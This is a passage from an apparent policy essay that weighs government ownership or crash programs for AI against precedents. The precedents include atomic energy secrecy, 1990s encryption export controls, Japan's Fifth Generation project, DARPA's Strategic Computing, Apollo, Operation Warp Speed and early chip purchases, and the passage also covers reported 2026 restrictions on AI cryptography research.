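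The proposed uses in schools and hospitals would face obstacles that money for AI does not remove. Local districts run American schools, and hospitals would still need to change their records, rules and staffing. Chessen and Martell recognize part of this when they assign local implementation to states and civil society.

The comparison with Apollo is loose, since Apollo had one goal and a deadline, and its civilian benefits were by-products. Most of the adoption measures Chessen and Martell want would be just as useful if AGI never arrived, and Congress could fund them without invoking AGI or Apollo. Chessen and Martell might answer that Congress would not fund the measures otherwise.

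## Whether state control would slow diffusion and entrench secrecy

Chessen and Martell wanted an Apollo-style program partly because they thought Americans would distrust AI that the government built in secret. People who see AI as a normal technology similarly worry that if the government owned the leading AI companies, it might release less of what they made, and that the secrecy could be hard to end. The United States has owned a major new technology this way once before, when Congress kept atomic energy secret and in government hands for years after World War II.

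### How secrecy outlived the bomb project

In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved the bomb project from the Army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Many scientists had campaigned for civilian control because they hoped it would bring more openness. But after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke that February, Congress wrote strict secrecy rules into the law.

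The act defined "restricted data" as all information about making atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material to generate power. Most military information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out from published physics. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". It stayed secret until the commission decided it was safe to publish, and anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could be executed.

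The government also owned all the nuclear material and nearly all the plants that could make it. A company could not own a power reactor or the fuel for one. Congress even barred the sharing of nuclear secrets with Britain, which had helped build the bomb and went on to test its own in 1952.

Congress partly opened the nuclear field in 1954. Companies could now build and run reactors under license, and employees with security clearances could see much of the restricted data. But the government owned the fuel until 1964, and the category of restricted data still exists. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information.

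### What held back nuclear power

The monopoly probably delayed American nuclear power. A reactor in Idaho first generated electricity in December 1951, enough to light four bulbs. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger station in 1956. The first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started in December 1957. But the Soviet and British plants also belonged to the state and came out of secret weapons programs, so state ownership alone can't explain why the Americans were third.

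Cost explains more of the delay than secrecy does. In 1951 the commission gave groups of companies clearances to study its reactor secrets. The companies reported that reactors could generate electricity, but not at a competitive price unless the government also bought the plutonium. Even with access to the secrets, they did not want to pay for a reactor. After the 1954 act, it still took nine years for a utility to order a plant on the expectation that its electricity would be cheaper than coal power.

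Utilities then ordered more than 200 reactors in about a decade and later canceled roughly half of them. No American utility completed a reactor ordered after 1973 until 2023. Chessen and Martell blame lost public trust, but the timing does not fit well. Orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity was growing more slowly and construction costs were rising. In polls at the time, more Americans still favored nuclear power than opposed it, and the Three Mile Island accident did not happen until 1979.

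Secrecy may also have damaged trust. In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission's experts estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill about 45,000 people. The commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, withheld the study until 1973. Congress broke up the commission the next year, largely because of that double role. A government that owned OpenAI and also judged whether its models were safe would have the same conflict of interest.

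France's nuclear program is good evidence that state ownership need not slow a technology down. The state-owned electricity company built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, and they came to supply about three quarters of the country's power. But the same company built and used the reactors, whereas AI has to spread through millions of firms that each decide whether to adopt it.

### The encryption controls

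Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a different precedent, the American attempt to control encryption in the 1990s. The government restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, though it never owned the companies that wrote the software. As a result, companies often sold a weaker version abroad. Many exported products used 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. Products sold at home could use 128 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, found a 40-bit key in eight days using idle computers.

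*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recounts how protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer whom prosecutors investigated for three years, had his code published as a book that people abroad could buy and scan. In 1999 a panel of federal judges agreed that the Constitution protected source code as speech, and in January 2000 the Clinton administration lifted most of the limits on exporting encryption, which had held back online commerce. Congress then made electronic signatures legally valid, which Narayanan and Kapoor credit with helping people trust online transactions.

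Some of the damage outlasted the controls. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old weak keys, because programmers had never removed the code for them.

Britain offers a clearer example of how state secrecy can keep a useful invention from the public. Between 1970 and 1973, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, worked out public-key encryption, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997. American academics reinvented the idea and published it in 1976 and 1977, and companies used it in the products that online shopping depends on. If the academics had needed a security clearance to study the subject, the public would probably have waited much longer for the technology.

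The encryption controls are a weaker precedent for the most dangerous uses of AI, because encryption mainly protects people. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a closer case, a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Its first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that passed punished only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Congress could narrow the law because it could separate the criminals from the information, which is harder with a method that works for anyone who learns it.

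### How a takeover could slow the spread of AI

After taking over a company, officials would have to decide which employees could see its models and methods. Clearance delays and citizenship rules would shrink the research staff, and the Chinese researchers American companies depend on would be the hardest to keep. The remaining staff would also find it harder to work together, because classified work needs separate rooms and computers, and even people with clearances see only what their own task requires. An engineer building a hospital product might no longer be able to ask a researcher why the model misreads certain scans. A secret contract would put the same restrictions on the people working on it, but the company could exempt its other staff and products.

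Officials would probably review papers before publication too. Contracts do not have to lead to this, since federal policy has left the results of government-funded basic research unrestricted since 1985 unless an agency formally classifies them. Public ownership could make some work more open. The Freedom of Information Act lets citizens request records from federal agencies but not from OpenAI, although agencies can withhold classified records. Schneier and Sanders expect a public lab overseen by Congress to be more open than the companies are, which seems plausible as long as the Pentagon does not run it.

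A takeover that merged the developers would leave customers with less choice. A company that dislikes OpenAI's prices or rules can now go to Anthropic or Google. If one state supplier replaced all three, the obvious alternative would be the Chinese open models that Airbnb and DoorDash already use. AI might then spread almost as fast as before, but more of it would be Chinese, which few supporters of a takeover want. A contract program would keep the current suppliers in business, although it could help the largest outgrow the rest.

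The state would also decide when to release each model. Officials would be blamed if a criminal misused a model and get very little credit if it helped ten thousand small firms, so they would tend to wait. The effect of a delay depends on how far behind the free models are. If they trail by three months, the American model would still be two months ahead after a one-month review. After a four-month review, it would already be worse than the free ones. A government that was only a customer could not delay sales to anyone else unless its contract gave it that right.

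Finally, the system would have fewer defenses if something went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about single points of failure applies to leaked model weights as well as software flaws. The danger would be greater because officials would have focused on guarding the models and neglected the hospitals and power grids that attackers would target.

Gibbons, who studies the nuclear analogy, worries about how few people make the decisions. The American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. She sees a similar concentration of responsibility in AI, where individuals such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei decide to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the analogy is helpful when it draws attention to this. Nationalization would not obviously fix the problem, because it might replace several executives with one president. Some nuclear-armed countries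 require more than one person to agree to a launch, and a public AI agency could adopt a similar rule for releases. This would probably slow releases.

But Gibbons points out that a nuclear launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while the harm from an AI model comes later, when people with access to it use it maliciously. She quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. This is a good reason not to copy nuclear secrecy. The public loses nothing when the government hides a warhead design, but hiding a model would prevent hospitals from using it.

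### The advocates' reply

Supporters of state control can answer that the present openness mostly benefits China. Harris and Harris (2025) judged in the Gladstone AI report *America's Superintelligence Project* that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Employees told them that foreign governments were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab". American agencies cannot legally spy on American companies, so the Harrises think Chinese officials may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does. In their view, the United States has no lead over China to lose until it secures the companies.

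Most of this testimony is anonymous, and the Harrises blacked out parts of their report. They also cite public cases in which a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms and Chinese hackers obtained a Microsoft key that gave them access to customers' encrypted data. These cases show that Chinese spies sometimes succeed, but not that they regularly steal the best models. If they did, one might expect Chinese models to trail by less than several months. But a company that released a stolen model would risk revealing the theft.

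The advocates also argue that some capabilities should not spread at all. A method for making a deadly virus does not become safer as more people learn it, and it has few ordinary uses that would justify the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor usually reply that defenders benefit from the same tools as attackers. That is persuasive when a software company can fix a flaw within days, but less so for biological weapons or a weakness in encryption built into millions of devices.

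Finally, the advocates can point out that the companies are already secretive, and that a public agency would at least have to answer to Congress. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how it had trained it, citing competition and safety. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence about its research from public view. Harris and Harris report that executives at some companies shut down employees who asked for better security, and a former researcher told them that companies were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government.

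The Harrises want the secrecy to end eventually, and they propose an "offramp" that would give ordinary Americans the benefits of what a superintelligence project had built. Congress created something like an offramp for atomic energy in 1954, but it took eight years, and companies then had to wait another ten to own their fuel. An agency that planned an offramp in advance might be faster, if its officials were willing to give up control.

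The evidence of theft supports stronger security more than it supports government ownership. The Harrises themselves recommend steps the government could take without a national project, and Congress could require every developer of powerful models to follow the same security standards. Government ownership would mainly help if companies refused to pay for security or could not be trusted to enforce it.

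### Restricted release of cyber-capable models

According to Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Anthropic slowed the release of its model Mythos 5 in the spring of 2026 because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. The company did this without a state owner forcing it to, even though it had an interest in selling the model as widely as possible.

Withholding a model can gain time, but perhaps not much. The House investigators found that an open Chinese model had matched a withheld American one at cyberattacks within five months. As long as foreign developers can catch up that quickly, a state monopoly would gain the government no more time than the company gained by withholding its model.

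Narayanan and Kapoor agree that five months is still useful if defenders can use the restricted model to find and fix flaws. In their reply to Thompson, they describe voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that could help defenders prepare if the government did it well. They also call Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which finds flaws in software, important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small agencies need help too. They object to restrictions that become permanent. A nuclear treaty can last for decades, but they expect new digital technologies to keep raising the same questions, so the government would keep gaining power over what people could publish.

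The government has also been restricting models without telling the public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) examined unreleased models more thoroughly than people knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and did not know why officials kept it quiet.

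Secret rules can slow a technology more than strict public ones. A developer can't design a model to meet a standard it has never seen, and customers can't plan for a product that may disappear. Secret decisions are also hard to challenge in court. Anthropic could sue over its blacklisting partly because Hegseth had announced it.

### The pause in cryptography research

The NSA's intervention in cryptography is the closest the government has come to controlling AI research directly. Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. By VandeHei's account, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials worried that China might steal the work and asked the companies to pause. The New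 York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further research limited to a small team that coordinated with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

A Reuters investigation in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported that Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October and that Google's had practically stopped in November. The NSA was considering whether to require clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and to demand a first look at any significant findings. It also wanted to make it harder for customers to use commercial models to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them.

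Like the 1946 rules for atomic energy, the proposals would make a discovery secret because of its subject, whoever made it. Some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own results. The government usually requires clearances for people who do sensitive work for it, and has rarely required them for theoretical science. Here the NSA needed neither a contract nor ownership. It asked, and the companies apparently agreed, although it is hard to know how free they felt to refuse after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

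In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had limited access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

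They did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies had reportedly stopped their own research at the government's request, so the citation reads like a polite objection.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed cooperation between companies and security agencies and agreed that researchers should be careful about disclosing flaws in systems that people use. She objected to slowing the research itself, because people trust an encryption method only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and a pause leaves flaws in place and defenders unaware of them. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on which products people buy.

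The security expert Christopher Soghoian was blunter, telling Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead, though the comparison is rough because the 90 days refers to the models' general abilities and the pause affects only one line of research.

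The NSA still has a reasonable case for a short pause. Replacing the encryption in banks, phones and government systems takes years, and publishing a method for breaking it before that work is finished would help criminals. The pause does little harm to ordinary users such as hospitals, which do not need AI that breaks codes. Altman, whose company's research was among the work affected, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". The NSA also warned the public on December 2, sooner than the companies had expected.

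But nobody has announced when the pause will end. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. In 2017 hackers published one of its tools, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had reportedly known about for more than five years. Criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. If the NSA had the right to see every AI company's findings first, it could be tempted to leave some weaknesses unfixed for its own use, and a single theft from the agency could then expose all of them.

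### Where the secrecy comes from

Commercial rivalry seems to explain most of the secrecy about ordinary training methods. OpenAI cited competition when it withheld details of how it trained GPT-4, which was far less dangerous than the models of 2026. Public ownership could reduce this kind of secrecy. In 2025, public institutions in Switzerland released the language model Apertus together with its training data and methods, which commercial developers rarely do. However, Apertus was not among the most capable models, so its developers had little reason to keep this information secret.

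Private companies made the cryptography discoveries and restricted them, so the danger of the capabilities explains the secrecy much better than ownership does. The companies also judged each result separately. On November 30, while its sensitive research was reportedly on hold, Anthropic published other findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser thought one of the published attacks would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use. If all AI-assisted cryptography had been born secret, Anthropic would have needed permission to publish these findings.

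State control extends secrecy to harmless subjects and makes it last longer. The Atomic Energy Commission hid a study of reactor accidents, though it would not have helped anyone build a bomb, and GCHQ kept an encryption method of enormous civilian value secret for 24 years. GCHQ's secrecy did less damage because outsiders were free to work on the same problem. Private AI companies provide some of the same protection now, since each can publish what another hides, but a government takeover that banned private training would remove it.

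The secrecy objection is therefore strongest against a takeover justified by danger or by a race with China, because security agencies would probably run it. It is much weaker against Schneier and Sanders's rescue plan, which might leave the public with more information than it has now. Against a crash program run through contracts, its strength depends mostly on whether the government classifies the work, which the commission did not specify.

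The claim that state control would slow the use of AI is harder to support. American customers could turn to Chinese open models, and the restrictions of 2026 mostly affected hacking and code-breaking, which few businesses need. A takeover would slow diffusion more if the government also restricted open models to protect its monopoly. Congress could reduce the risk by giving every secrecy rule an expiry date, so officials would have to justify renewing it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had no such date, and its category of restricted data has lasted 80 years.

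## What earlier government technology programs show

Governments have tried to speed up AI before. Japan started its Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982, and the United States followed in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Neither produced the thinking machines its backers had described, although both had useful results. Apollo reached its goal, and Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid-19 vaccines, largely did too. These programs can be compared by whether outsiders could check whether the goal had been met, whether the state bought the work or ran it, and whether anyone outside the program used the result.

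### Japan's Fifth Generation project

By 1979, officials at Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry thought the country's computer makers had caught up with their foreign rivals, and they wanted a project that would break new ground. A committee held more than a hundred meetings before choosing one. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account of the plan by Koichi Furukawa, who worked on it. Ordinary computers carried out one instruction after another, but the planners wanted machines that would run many processors at once and reason from stored knowledge. They chose to build on Prolog, a programming language in which a person writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows.

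The target was a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second. An inference is a single step of reasoning, such as using records of who is whose parent to work out that someone is a grandparent. The ministry paid about 54 billion yen over 11 years, most of it after the third year. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts this to about $417 million. A new institute called ICOT did the research. The computer manufacturers owned it jointly and lent it about 100 engineers, by Ishikawa's count.

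ICOT met its speed target, reaching 150 million inferences a second according to an evaluation by the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues. They also found that ICOT had built its applications only as demonstrations and that nobody had used them. The manufacturers lost interest because customers did not want the applications and few programmers used Prolog. In June 1992 The New York Times reported that the ministry was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. In the article, which Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, acknowledged criticism that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals."

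Some Japanese observers think this judgment is unfair. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the ministry never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive and was funding basic research that would benefit every country. The planning documents do mention contributing to world science. But *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the programming language, describes the purpose as boosting Japan's computer industry, and the companies that lent their engineers presumably hoped the work would lead to products.

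The Fifth Generation project counts against the argument that a crash program mainly needs a goal that officials can check. Its goal, more inferences per second, was easy to measure, but almost no customer needed the extra speed. Perplexity would be a poor target for an AGI program for much the same reason.

The hardware also became outdated while ICOT was building it. *ICOT Evaluation Report* (Tick, 1992) describes the complaint that the project tried to leap past ordinary microprocessors, which got faster every year. Much of ICOT's software needed its own special machines, so the ministry had to fund two more years of work to move it to ordinary ones. A company selling computers would probably have noticed sooner that customers were going elsewhere, but ICOT had a ten-year plan and a guaranteed sponsor.

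The most lasting contribution of Japan's Fifth Generation project may have been the people it trained. Tick, who spent a year at ICOT, the project's research institute, recalled that it gave engineers from rival companies email and a reason to talk to each other, and that unusually many of them earned doctorates or became professors. Some changed employers, which was rare in Japan at the time. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, agree that lending researchers to a temporary institute was a good way to spread knowledge in a country where people seldom changed jobs, but they doubt that the project is a model for others. American AI researchers already move between companies often, so a similar institute would add less in the United States.

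The project also prompted European governments to set up joint research programs, including Britain's Alvey program, and Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, credits it with bringing European universities and companies together. Several of these evaluators worked in the same field as ICOT or had been its guests, which is a reason to discount their praise somewhat. But Tick's main suggestion was critical of the project. He thought a permanent computer science institute could bring all the same benefits without the pressure to deliver advanced products by a deadline.

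### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Feigenbaum had helped to alarm Americans about Japan with a 1983 book, written with Pamela McCorduck. That year the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, began the Strategic Computing Initiative. The program had spent just over $1 billion by 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA wanted machines that could see, hear, speak and think. It planned to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together until they combined into machine intelligence.

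Two of the program's founders disagreed about how to reach its goals. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve the underlying technology and see what it made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted products the armed forces could recognize, because he had to persuade Congress. According to *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020), Congress would not fund the program without concrete objectives and milestones. Cooper therefore promised an autonomous land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage battles.

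These were much better goals than "machine intelligence", because anyone could see whether a vehicle had crossed a field. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that Lockheed and McDonnell won contracts totaling $22 million for the pilot's assistant and offered to cover half the costs, because they hoped to win the far larger contract for a new fighter. In March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised a simulated pilot on evasive action. The computing for a 30-minute flight took 180 minutes, which was on schedule because the planners expected faster computers.

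The pilot's assistant never reached a working cockpit, and DARPA also canceled the land vehicle. The battle-management work gave the Navy two useful planning programs. Speech recognition met or beat the goals of the 1983 plan, and both the armed forces and companies adopted it. The failures were in technologies that the rest of the program depended on. Researchers could build an expert system, a program that follows rules taken from human specialists, for one job at a time, but not a general one. Computer vision did not become good enough to guide a vehicle reliably across country.

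Roland and Shiman explain this by comparing Strategic Computing with Apollo. They think managers can plan a complex system when its components exist or are within reach, as they were for Apollo's spacecraft. Strategic Computing's managers were trying to schedule work that depended on future inventions, and they kept changing the plan. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme in ten years. By the end, DARPA had dropped machine intelligence as a goal in favor of very fast computers, which were achievable.

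Supporters of a crash program could object that Strategic Computing was tiny. It cost about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.002% of American GDP, which is a two-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. The objection has some force, because AI later benefited enormously from more computing power. But most researchers in both countries were working on programs made of explicit rules, and modern AI came from neural networks, which learn from examples. In 1989 a small neural network steered Carnegie Mellon University's experimental van after training on pictures of roads. DARPA was the van's main sponsor, so it was already funding work on the better method, but only as a minor part of its portfolio. With a hundred times the money, DARPA would probably have built much bigger rule-based systems first.

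That argument is weaker now, because developers have a method that has kept improving for years. The argument still applies if AGI needs something today's models lack, and nobody knows whether it does.

The initiative had some unexpected benefits. One program that grew out of it planned the movement of military cargo. By one account that Roland and Shiman repeat without showing the calculation, its use in the 1991 Gulf War was worth more than everything the initiative had spent on AI. The American lead over Japan in AI and software also widened during the decade, although chip companies, Microsoft and the film industry deserve part of the credit. Some of the initiative's supporters thought the Japanese had been on the wrong path from the start, so the United States might have kept its lead without racing.

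The government never reviewed the results. DARPA stopped mentioning the program, which ended in June 1993 without an announcement. DARPA had commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but withdrew funding before they finished, and Roland later had to file a freedom of information request to learn what the program had cost. One DARPA official had worried that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that an unfavorable one would help the agency's enemies. Congress could make sure an AI program is reviewed by ordering an independent review when it first approves the money.

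### Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

NASA met President Kennedy's highly visible goal for Apollo in July 1969, five months before his deadline. In 1965 about 410,000 people worked on NASA's programs, more than nine in ten of them for contractors or universities.

Apollo's success did not protect it from cuts. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975. The agency canceled the last three planned landings, and nobody has walked on the moon since December 1972. That was reasonable for a program that had done what Kennedy asked. The precedent is more worrying for a crash program meant to secure a lasting lead in AI, because politicians may lose interest once someone declares victory, when the work of spreading AI through schools and hospitals would only be starting.

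Operation Warp Speed, which the Trump administration announced in May 2020, is a better model for a technology that many people have to use. It aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The government backed six vaccine candidates from private companies, using three technologies, so that one failure would not end the program. It paid some companies to build up manufacturing before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked. General Groves had accepted the same kind of deliberate waste at the bomb plants. Officials also used the Defense Production Act to put vaccine makers' supply orders ahead of other customers'.

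In July 2020 the U.S. government also agreed to pay Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorized the vaccine. Pfizer took no U.S. government money for development and carried the risk of failure itself, while BioNTech received funding from the German government.

The test that the vaccines had to pass was unusually good. In June 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told companies that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 44,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. Of the 170 who fell ill with Covid-19 in the main analysis, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. As the groups were almost equal in size, the vaccine prevented about 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases. Neither Pfizer nor Warp Speed officials could change the threshold after seeing the result, and the FDA's own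 scientists reviewed the data. The FDA authorized the vaccine on December 11.

Two of the six candidates never won authorization in the United States. Distribution also fell behind at first. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but only about 3 million had received a first dose. The program had planned how to develop and manufacture the vaccines much more carefully than how clinics and pharmacies would give them to people. Still, about 200 million Americans were fully vaccinated by the end of 2021, so adoption took a year rather than decades. The doses were free, and a person could use one without reorganizing anything, which is rarely true of AI.

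Warp Speed also depended on existing science. Public agencies had funded research on related viruses and on this type of vaccine for many years. A program with the same money and contracts would have had little to buy in 1990, because much of that research had not yet been done.

### Government purchases of early chips

The early chip industry is the best evidence that a government can help a general-purpose technology spread by buying it. In 1958 and 1959, engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of material. The first ones were too expensive for most customers, but the Air Force bought them for the Minuteman II missile and NASA bought them for Apollo's guidance computer. Both needed small, light and reliable electronics and could afford them.

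According to the economist John Tilton's figures, the government bought every integrated circuit that American companies made in 1962, at an average price of $50. By 1968 the average price had fallen to $2.33, and the government bought 37% of a far larger output. The large early orders let companies learn to make chips cheaply and then sell them to other customers.

The armed forces did much worse when they tried to choose the technology. The Army paid for a system of small stacked modules, and the Air Force paid Westinghouse to develop what it called molecular electronics. Integrated circuits overtook both. When the same officials bought guidance computers, they only had to say what the computers must do and could let companies compete over how to do it.

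Chips would probably have spread without these purchases, though later. More than a billion people already use AI, so AI companies hardly need the government as a first customer. Public purchases would help more where demand is weak, for instance in county clinics or small school districts. The government could also promise to buy an open American model that met a stated standard at a stated running cost. That would address the House chairmen's complaint about Chinese models more directly than a race to AGI would.

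### How AI differs from the bomb

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), the historian of science Joseph Martin and the philosopher of science Marta Halina ask why the bomb project worked so quickly. They wrote before ChatGPT, and some of the five differences they describe hold up better today than others.

Their most important point is that physicists had done the hard science before the Manhattan Project began. This is close to Levin and Maas's condition that researchers must already have broken the problem into parts. The difference from AGI has narrowed since 2019, because developers have found that they can reliably improve models by adding computing power, data and practice, without a theory of intelligence. The other technical difference, the lack of an agreed test for AGI, is as serious a problem as it was in 2019.

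The other differences Martin and Halina see between the Manhattan Project and an AI project are in their circumstances. The arrival of refugees from Europe had concentrated an extraordinary number of physicists in one country, and the war let the government put them to work on one goal. Martin and Halina thought the project's budget, roughly $30 billion in today's terms, was far beyond what any government would give one AI project. Private companies now invest far more than that, but they compete with one another, so the money is split among rival projects. The Manhattan Project's scientists also feared a Nazi bomb. Fear of China now plays a similar part in the argument for racing, though many AI researchers do not share it.

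Proponents of the normal technology view accept only one similarity between the Manhattan Project and AI, which is that the people who build a technology seldom control how governments use it. In June 1945 physicists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning and predicted an arms race. Officials used the bomb anyway. The similarity is closer if the state runs AI development. Anthropic could keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in 2026 because it still owned Claude, whereas the Chicago physicists did not own the bomb and so had nothing to withhold.

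Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. The grid grew piece by piece, largely under private ownership, and governments regulated it as it spread. The comparison fits how people have adopted AI so far, but it would fit less well if AI began to improve itself.

### Buying compared with owning

| Program | Could outsiders check the goal? | Who did the work | Did the result spread? |
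|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | The speed target, yes | Company engineers at a state-funded institute | The skills did, the machines did not |
| Strategic Computing | The military products, yes; machine intelligence, no | Universities and companies under contract | Speech recognition and planning software did |
| Apollo | Yes | Mostly contractors, to NASA's requirements | Not the landings, though NASA's orders helped the chip industry |
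| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Private companies | Yes, within about a year |
| Early chip purchases | Yes | Private companies | Yes, within about a decade |

In the two programs whose technology spread best, the government described a product, promised to buy it and left the companies free to sell it to others. This supports contracts over government ownership, but only for products that officials can describe. The commission's AGI program would also use contracts, but it would resemble Strategic Computing more than Warp Speed unless Congress replaced AGI with a narrower goal.

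Contracts can also distort a market. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that DARPA had made no major purchases of new machines from rivals of Intel and Thinking Machines. These two makers of highly parallel computers together held about two thirds of the commercial market. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the next year, and some observers blamed DARPA's support, which they said had shielded the company from customers.

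The companies stayed private in all five programs, so none of them was a test of nationalization. The closest evidence comes from atomic energy, where state ownership came with decades of secrecy, and from France's reactors, which the state built quickly and well. These two cases support different conclusions about nationalization, and both concern a single industry in which the state was often its own customer.

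Five famous programs are a poor sample. People remember Apollo and Warp Speed because they worked, and the Fifth Generation because it frightened Americans. The programs also differed in size, period and urgency, so almost any pattern among them could be a coincidence. Someone who started from failed weapons programs or successful state railways could produce a different table.

Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* measures how many patents Japanese companies obtained before, during and after they took part in a large number of government-sponsored research groups. The groups worked best when they concentrated on basic research and when members had a lot to learn from one another. They did slightly worse when the members sold competing products. Patents are only a rough measure of useful results, and these groups were far smaller than any AGI project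 would be. But a government that merged OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be asking direct competitors to share their most valuable methods to win a race rather than to do basic research.
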